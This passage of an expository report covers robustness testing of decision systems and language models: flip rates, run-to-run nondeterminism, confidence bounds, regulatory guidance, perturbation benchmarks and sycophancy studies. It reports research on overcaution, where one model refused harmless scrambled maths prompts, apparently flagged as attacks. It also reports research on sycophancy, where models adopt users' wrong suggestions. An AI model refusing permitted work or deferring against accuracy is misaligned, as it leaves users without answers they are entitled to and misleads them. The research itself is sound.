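The tester also has to choose between an average and a worst-case score. Suppose 20 variants of each of 100 cases produce 40 flips in 2,000 runs, an average of 2 percent. All 40 flips might come from two cases, leaving the other 98 steady. Or they might come from 40 different cases, so that 40 percent of patients could receive a different answer after some small change. A worst-case score, which counts a case as fragile if any variant flips it, would be 2 percent in the first situation and 40 percent in the second.

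Worst-case scores rise with the number of variants tested. If each variant independently has a 1 percent chance of flipping the answer, 20 variants will flip about 18 percent of cases at least once, and 100 variants will flip about 63 percent. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester reports how many variants they tried. The average is a better guide to the effect of accidental errors, such as typos, while the worst case matters more if someone may be searching for a weakness.

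None of these scores measures how a change affects the patient. In MYCIN, a new list of organisms often led to the same drug. Suppose one prescribing system changes the drug in ten of 100 cases, always to one that works equally well. Another changes it in only two, but both times to a drug that does not treat the infection. The first has five times the flip rate, but most physicians would still prefer it. The tester can rank the two without knowing exactly how harmful each kind of change is. The second system is worse if one dangerous change matters more than five harmless ones, which a physician can easily judge.

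### When the same input gives different answers

A tester can attribute a changed answer to a perturbation only if the system would have given the same answer again to the original input. MYCIN generally would have, but a language model may not, because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random from the probable ones. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token, but this does not always remove all the variation.

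In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the variation that remains when the temperature is zero. Given the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, a Qwen model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a tester comparing the exact text would have recorded a difference that doesn't matter to readers.

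The variation came from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Because a computer rounds as it goes, the order can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits and added 4 to 1,000 twice would round 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice. After the researchers fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. ISO/IEC includes a related check for developers who move a network to different hardware, where both the arithmetic and its order may change.

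An answer can also be right in one run and wrong in another. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five language models ten times on each of eight tasks, using settings that should have made their answers repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs. Results on a single problem can vary even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the round-table problem in MATH-Perturb in half of its attempts. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so a tester should measure the variation again for the model in use.

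The tester first runs the original input many times to find how often two runs disagree. Suppose a model recommends treatment in 90 percent of runs on a patient's original record. Two of those runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. If the tester rewords the record and the new answers disagree with the old ones 18 percent of the time, there is no sign that the rewording had any effect. If they disagree 34 percent of the time, the tester can attribute the extra 16 percentage points to the rewording.

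This subtraction can go wrong, because a perturbation may also make the model more or less consistent. Suppose the model recommends treatment in 70 percent of runs on the original record and 90 percent of runs on the reworded one. Answers to the two versions again disagree 34 percent of the time, but two runs on the original now disagree 42 percent of the time. Subtracting gives -8 points, although the rewording has clearly changed the model's behaviour.

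The tester can avoid this by repeating the perturbed input as well and subtracting the average of the two baselines. If p and q are the shares of runs that recommend treatment before and after the perturbation, the result is

[p(1 - q) + q(1 - p)] - [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)] = (p - q)².

In the example, this is 0.34 - 0.30 = 0.04, the square of the 0.20 difference between the shares. It is zero only when the shares are equal. For a yes-or-no answer, comparing p and q directly may be simpler.

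The tester needs about 60 runs on each version of a single patient's record to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 70 to 90 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With many patients, fewer runs per patient are enough if the question is about the average effect.

Some testers instead compare the most common answer from several runs, which can hide changes in how often the system gives each answer. In the last example, the most common answer is "treat" both before and after the rewording, so the flip rate would be zero. But if the clinic runs the system only once per patient, the chance of no treatment is 30 percent with the original wording and 10 percent with the new wording.

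### How many cases does a low flip rate need?

A tester who finds no flips in 100 cases cannot conclude that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 - p)¹⁰⁰. This drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.03, so a true rate as high as about 3 percent is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. In general, the upper limit after n independent cases without a flip is about 3/n. Three flips in 100 cases is compatible with true rates from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

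Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty for failures over time. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another n hours. Catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Supporting a claim of that reliability through tests alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

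Engineers can conclude more from failure-free testing if they already have strong reasons to trust a design. If they are 95 percent confident that a system contains no relevant faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to systems built on machine learning, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to justify the initial confidence. Testers of such systems may have to rely on the number of cases alone.

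These calculations all require independent cases, and variants of one case are not independent. Twenty versions of one patient's record share the same illness and the same distance from the threshold. If one version does not flip, the others probably won't either. With m variants of each case, a common approximation for the number of independent cases that the runs are worth is

runs / (1 + (m - 1)ρ),

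where ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same case. The table applies this to five patients with 20 variants each, assuming that none of the 100 runs produced a flip.

| Correlation between variants | Equivalent independent cases | Highest flip rate compatible with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

When no run flips, the results contain no information about ρ, so a cautious tester would use the last row and count only the patients. The 400 perturbed runs from ten cases with twenty inputs then give an upper limit of 26 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if all 400 runs were independent. When some runs do flip, the tester can calculate a flip rate for each case and judge the uncertainty from how much those rates differ. Ng and Abramson's 300 diagnoses at each noise level, for example, came from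 60 cases, so they carry much less information than 300 separate patients would.

This makes many runs on a few judged cases less useful. But a tester who only wants to measure how often the answers change can use unjudged cases, as ISO/IEC points out for tests that compare one output with another. A hospital with 2,000 old records would learn more about its overall flip rate by perturbing each record once than by perturbing 100 of them 20 times.

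### What official documents ask for

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly let the organisation that builds or uses the system decide how much variation is acceptable. None of the documents below sets a numerical limit, but they differ on how much justification the organisation should give.

American bank regulators came closest to adopting Rushby's proposal. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (in letter SR 11-7) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same guidance on the risk of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The regulators told banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and parameters, where appropriate, and to check that the outputs stayed within "an expected range" (OCC, 2011). Unexpectedly large changes in the outputs could indicate an unstable model. They also told banks to vary several inputs at once to look for interactions, and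 to plan how to act on the results, such as by relying less on the model or limiting its use. The regulators did not specify how wide the expected range should be.

Those instructions no longer apply because the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter dated 17 April 2026. The text attached to the letter, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention sensitivity analysis. It refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

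The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. It excludes rule-based software too, if the software does not rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank's own policies are supposed to cover whatever the guidance does not. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies were still planning in July 2026 to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

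The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical tests. It was still a draft in December 2025, when ISO/IEC circulated it for comment and warned that it could change.

The draft gives the most detailed instructions of these documents. The organisation must describe where it will use the system, identify the perturbations the system is likely to meet there, and test them separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. It must also set a threshold for each test in advance and justify it in writing. The network counts as robust on a given test if its failure rate is below the threshold. For two of the more mathematical measures, including an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes a decision, the draft advises using the results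 only to compare networks.

Setting the threshold in advance prevents a developer from seeing a flip rate of 4 percent and then deciding that 5 percent is acceptable. The developer could still choose 5 percent at the start, so the written justification for the threshold matters as much as its timing.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will be legally binding, but its wording is much more general. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It also asks the European Commission to encourage work on ways to measure these qualities. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law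 that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects for a machine-learning system, and suggests asking whether that evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For instance, if someone independently checks every output of a software tool, the tool may not need formal approval.

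Most of EASA's work on AI is still guidance or proposals. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications based on the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August, adding symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems.

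### Deriving a limit from the harm

A single limit for all systems would make little sense. A flip rate of 1 percent might be fine for a program that recommends road repairs but disastrous for one that controls an aircraft. An organisation can often derive its own limit from the harm it is prepared to accept. The Draper team used a calculation of this kind to set the limit for its aircraft at a veto of no more than about one real failure in 15,000.

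A hospital could do something similar for its prescribing system. Suppose it treats 10,000 patients a year and one record in ten contains a small error of the kind the tester imitated. That makes 1,000 patients whose prescriptions could change. Suppose also that one changed prescription in 20 would seriously harm the patient. At a flip rate of 2 percent, the errors would change 20 prescriptions and harm one patient a year. If the hospital will accept no more than one such harm in ten years, the flip rate must be 0.2 percent or lower.

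By the rule of 3/n, the tester would need about 1,500 independent cases without a flip to support that limit at 95 percent confidence. The hospital could also reduce the harm from each flip. If a pharmacist caught nine in ten of the harmful prescriptions, the acceptable flip rate would rise to 2 percent, and 150 cases without a flip would be enough. The acceptable rate depends on estimates, and the hospital should vary those too. If one changed prescription in ten were harmful instead of one in 20, the acceptable flip rate would be half as high and the tester would need twice as many cases.

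## What do perturbed inputs reveal about language models?

Text has no obvious small step like the one from 0.8 to 0.7, so testers of language models rewrite a request as different users might have written it and see whether the answer changes. The table shows five common kinds of rewriting. The original question is "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?", with vitamin C as option A and vitamin D as option B.

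| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling | "Which vitamn prevents scurvy?" |
| Layout | "QUESTION - Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" |
| Wording | "Scurvy is prevented by which vitamin?" |
| Order of the options | Vitamin D becomes option A and vitamin C option B |
| Irrelevant detail | "My brother, a sailor, asked me which vitamin prevents scurvy." |

After reordering the options, the tester has to compare the chosen text instead of the chosen letter, because the right answer has moved from A to B.

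### Checking that the meaning is the same

Carelessly rewriting an input can change its correct answer, as when a single typo turns "now" into "not". One safeguard is to allow only edits that follow strict rules. For example, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses controlled synonyms and rearranges sentences according to their grammar. Freer rewriting gives more variety but needs more checking. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service that can translate a text into another language and back, which changes the text more when the other language is more distant from the original. A separate language model judged whether the service's example pairs still meant the same.

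*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewrite if the right answer stays the same and the text still contains everything needed to find it. A language model judged 100 samples of each kind of edit on each test set. Three experts also checked 35 samples of each of the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8 percent of the judged rewrites kept all the crucial information. If that figure holds for every kind of edit, lost information can explain only about 0.2 percentage points of any fall in accuracy.

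Testers can also check rewrites by comparing a model's answers to the original and rewritten problems. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini's answers to mathematics problems and their paraphrases matched at rates often above 95 percent. When the numbers changed, the rate was typically below 10 percent. This check identifies a bad batch of rewrites, but a tester who discarded every paraphrase with a different answer would also discard the fragile outputs the test is meant to find.

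### Layout in 2023

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much prompt layout alone could affect the models of the time. It defined a grammar in which a prompt format consists of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the characters that follow each label and the spacing between the parts. Putting a label in capitals or replacing a colon with a dash gives another format that a user could plausibly have chosen.

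"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested versions of LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, the study sampled ten prompt formats and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the sensitivity to formatting.

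The spread in a model's scores across prompt formats tends to grow with the number of formats tried, but it still matters when comparing models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points with one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14 percent of the time.

### Typos, layout and paraphrase on newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models. The table covers six multiple-choice test sets on subjects from school science to logic. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in accuracy under the most harmful edit in the group, averaged over the six sets. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

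| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits harmed the commercial models about as much as the open ones, while padding harmed them far less. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made some questions easier by using more standard language.

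These are worst cases, and the typical loss was smaller. Three of the most damaging word-level edits lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, or 2.4 when it reasoned step by step before answering. GPT-5's accuracy might also have fallen less if it had used more than minimal reasoning. But the effects of edits can compound. When the researchers applied two edits in succession to the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B, a small model, by about 45 points.

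Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. They score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then divide the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The variance within a question comes from its different wordings. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and answers the other 10 correctly with half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 85 percent, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The variance within questions is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 20 percent of the total.

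In the study, this share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It is easy to misread because it also depends on how many questions a model always gets wrong. A model that always gets 98 questions right and is inconsistent on two has a share of 51 percent, although it is steadier than the one in the example. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the share also includes any variation that would occur between runs of the same prompt.

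### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can solve familiar arithmetic problems after the details change. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. New numbers change the answer but not the method, so a tester should expect the same accuracy, not the same output. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

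Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all open-weight. Because the 50 versions of a problem are not independent, the analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole templates, not single questions. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

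The researchers also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so a problem with the numbers 5 and 20 scores 2, and one with 50 and 200 scores 4. After they allowed for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. They also rewrote the worked examples that came before each problem in the prompt, using four different styles. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change with any of the four styles.

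These results undermine the claim that every model loses accuracy on altered problems, but they do not show that the other 12 models are stable. The comparison uses only one original version of each problem, so each original answer changes the score by a full percentage point, and the test could easily miss a real loss of two or three points. Most of these models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

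Długosz and colleagues did not retest irrelevant clauses, which had lowered accuracy the most in the original study. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause had cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. That paper applies seven kinds of perturbation, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant context, and the stronger models coped with most changes of layout and wording. But irrelevant context can still mislead a stronger model. In an example from *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, OpenAI's o3 tried to use the numbers in sentences unrelated to the problem.

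Testers need to know how each study counts a flip to interpret such results. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ only in the characters' names or the format of a number, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a flip only if the model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, so it leaves out answers that change from wrong to right.

### Medical advice and the patient's tone

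Patients describe the same symptoms in different ways, and their style should not change the advice a model gives them. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether models meet this standard with 1,954 cases from an online medical forum, summaries of cancer patients, primary-care scenarios and dermatology cases. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap the patient's gender, remove all signs of gender, make the message more emotional or colloquial, or make it sound hesitant and anxious. For the gender rewrites, the researchers excluded cases in which gender mattered medically. They changed the tone only in the forum posts and cancer summaries. The originals and rewrites totaled 6,232 scenarios.

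For each scenario, five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. The researchers ran every scenario three times and took the majority answer. Ten physicians made the same decisions for 2,454 of the scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the right answer.

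GPT-4o agreed with that answer in 91.7 percent of the original cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the physicians. When rewrites made the tone more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. A clinic that used such a model to reduce its workload might therefore end up with more work, because the model could recommend unnecessary care to expressive patients.

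A new tone can also carry medical information, since someone who describes a pain more dramatically may seem to be in more pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
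|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | -1.3 | -3.7 | -0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -3.5 | -4.6 | -2.5 | -3.4 |
| GPT-4o | -3.6 | -2.2 | -6.0 | -2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | -13.0 | -6.9 | -16.3 | -15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | -14.2 | -0.7 | -12.5 | -19.5 |

The physicians' row is weak evidence of how steady physicians are, because the researchers chose cases in which the physicians' majority was stable. The models' losses are better evidence, because nobody selected the cases by how the models behaved. Even so, Gourabathina and colleagues concede that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two messages are clinically equivalent. A rewrite might make a case seem slightly more urgent without changing any physician's decision. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier collection of 800 clinical texts, told a model only to make the patient "sound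 more expressive", which left it free to add to the symptoms.

MedGemma was the steadiest model on these cases but the least accurate on the originals. None of the five is a leading model of 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of this kind on one that is.

### Is it the model or the scoring?

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently from the expected one. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways.

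The usual method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable as its answer. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", the letters A and B are both very improbable as the first thing it writes, and comparing them may reveal little about which answer it would have given. For open questions, a program extracts the answer using fixed rules and may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues instead had a language model read the whole reply and judge whether it meant the same as the right answer.

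On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also made the rankings of the four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring rules recognised equivalent expressions, the usual method was about as steady as the judge.

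This casts doubt on the largest spreads from 2023, because Sclar and colleagues' main results compared probabilities in the same way. However, their prompts included worked examples in the chosen format, which should have shown the models how to answer. Nobody knows how much of the 76-point spread would remain under better scoring.

In Hua and colleagues' study, people checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, at least one template changed the result, even though average accuracy barely changed. If each answer independently had a 2.6 percent chance of departing from the usual result, that would be enough to produce the 27 percent.

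The objection is strongest for template changes, which Hua and colleagues tested. They did not test typos or a patient's tone. The clinical study asked for yes-or-no decisions, which leave less room for a correct answer in an unexpected form. The *Brittlebench* prompts asked for a single letter, so some of the losses there could still be failures to reply in that form. Such a failure does no harm if a person reads the reply, but it matters if another program has to act on it.

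### Are newer models steadier?

On some tests, recent models' scores hardly change with prompt variations that might have affected older models more. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test with no special instructions, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent, Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8 and 98.6. However, the questions stayed the same and were easy for these models. GPT-5 lost nearly five points in *Brittlebench* when the testers added context to harder questions and allowed it only minimal reasoning.

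*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made much larger changes to the text of problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. Its 13 distortions included reversing the word order, mixing two problems together and writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. In nearly every case the prompt included instructions for recovering the original, so the mathematics stayed the same but the model had to decode the problem before solving it.

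Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47 percent for Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B, two open-weight models. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attack. If so, the drop is weak evidence about Claude's mathematical ability, though a user would still get no answer.

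The only results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 seem to come from a creative task. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on another planet and scored the creatures for novelty. It used the original prompt and five rewordings, with ten responses to each. Across the wordings, Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. But the wording that asked for an "organism" raised the scores of all four models tested. This shared shift may mean that the rewording changed the request itself, since an organism need not resemble an animal.

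Neither model appears to have published results on typos, layout or paraphrase for questions with known answers. The evidence up to early 2026 suggests that the best models have become much steadier when the layout or instructions change, but it is less encouraging for misspelled or damaged words.

### Do small changes grow over an agent's task?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a small change at the start could have a large effect by the end. If a rewording had an independent 1 percent chance of causing the task to fail at each of 50 steps, it would cause about 40 percent of tasks to fail. But an agent can also notice a mistake and try again, which might reduce or eliminate the effect of the rewording.

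*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each set of instructions. The robustness score is the success rate with the paraphrases divided by the success rate with the original instructions, capped at 1, so a fall from 60 to 54 percent gives a score of 0.9.

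The newest models were generally a little steadier than older ones, but many still did worse with paraphrased instructions. Most of the agents handled failing tools and changed data formats better than a reworded request. The score compares two averages, so gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others.

The general tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and the hardest need the most coordination between tools. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness. If small changes grew with every step, robustness should have been lowest on the hardest tasks. This evidence is only indirect, because a task's difficulty is not the same as its number of steps.

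Other studies show that disturbances can have delayed or hidden effects. In *AndroidReality* (2026), pop-ups and notifications interrupted agents while they operated a mobile phone. Some agents dismissed the interruption correctly but then failed a task they had completed without it, because they resumed at the wrong point or stopped too early. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports that perturbing the evidence in scientific tasks lowered the success rate by 21.7 percent but progress through the steps by only 1.2 percent. The agents kept working and reached wrong results, so a supervisor who checked only whether steps were complete would have seen almost no change.

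Long tasks can also reduce accuracy without any perturbation. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first, while the commercial models were less affected.

None of these studies measures how far a small change spreads from one step to the next, and no one appears to have published such a measurement. A tester would need to run the original and reworded tasks several times each and compare the agent's actions at every step. Repeated runs of the original can also drift apart over a long task, so the tester would need to check whether the two versions drift apart faster than those runs do.

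## What replaces certainty measures and rule factors in learned systems?

Rushby wanted testers to vary not only the input values but also the certainty attached to an input and the factors on the rules. A language model has no separate number for either. A physician could tell MYCIN that an organism was "rod" with a certainty of 0.8. Someone using a language model writes "I think it's rod-shaped" or "I'm certain it's rod-shaped", and the model's design doesn't specify how much that difference should count. The nearest thing to rule factors is the network's weights, which come from training and not from an expert.

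### Changing only how sure the user sounds

In an early test, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions to trivia questions and had GPT-3 continue the text, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's..." GPT-3 was right more often after expressions of doubt (47 percent) than after expressions of certainty (40 percent). The researchers found that in a popular collection of training text, expressions of doubt tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty in questions. GPT-3 may simply have continued each phrase the way such text usually continues.

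The user in that test never proposed an answer, so there was no claim to be certain about. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They gave 14 open-weight models more than 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong suggestion in 21 different wordings. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording, whether X was right or wrong. The user's stated confidence was among the three features that affected accuracy most, while claims of expertise changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

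The strongest wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28 percent. But a model that replies X may be answering the question as written, because the prompt includes what "we" think. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

Averaged over nine topics, wrong suggestions turned 19.5 percent of right answers wrong, and right suggestions turned 52.8 percent of wrong answers right. However, 4.5 percent of right answers became wrong even when the user had suggested the right answer. Deference cannot explain those flips, so some of the others probably came from the change of wording alone. Some flips to "wrong" answers also weren't clear errors. Models often changed their answer to "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", which can be correctly answered with snake, reptile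 or viper. For questions of this type, the "wrong" suggestion was sometimes just a broader or narrower label.

A tester can avoid disputes over right answers by asking questions that have none. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used moral dilemmas, debate topics and pairs of answers to compare. They pushed six models towards an answer and then away from it, with expressions that ranged from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Their score is

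S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when pushed towards it / share choosing it when pushed away).

A score of 0 means the push made no difference, and 0.3 means the model chose the answer about twice as often when pushed towards it. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty. On the comparisons, Llama 4 Scout's score for one type of sentence went from 0.28 to 1.83, a rise in the ratio from about 2 to about 68. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite on debate topics. When the user sounded certain, its average score was -0.35, so it was less than half as likely to agree.

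The largest scores need careful interpretation because they depend on a constant that Bhalla and Gligorić add to both shares. Without it, the ratio would be infinite if a model never chose the answer when pushed away from it. The constant is a millionth, and Mistral Large 3's highest score, 5.97, is almost the maximum it allows. A constant of a thousandth would have given about 3.

An instruction not to be sycophantic did little and made some models worse. Showing the models ten examples in which someone considers the opposite suggestion before answering worked much better. At the highest level of certainty, the examples lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02.

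### How much should the user's certainty count?

Some deference is reasonable. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a source that is independently right 80 percent of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right is now

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69,

so it should keep its answer but be less confident. If the source is right 95 percent of the time, the chance drops to 0.32 and the model should switch. A user who writes "I'm certain" gives the model no such figure, and people who say it are not all equally reliable.

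When a prompt gives a figure for a source's reliability, models use it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly. The prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source had been right before. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. MYCIN also gave more weight to more certain inputs, but it did so through a multiplication rule that its developers had written explicitly.

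The models also followed a user's wrong claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the reply. This suggests that they treat the claim as evidence and don't follow it merely to please the user.

A model that resists users' suggestions may also ignore good corrections. In another comparison, where half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 percent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, these rates rose to 27 and 98 percent. A simple sensitivity test would favour Opus 5, although it rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. The tester therefore needs right and wrong suggestions from both reliable and unreliable sources, with a different expected effect on the model's answer for each combination.

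### When a model grades confident writing

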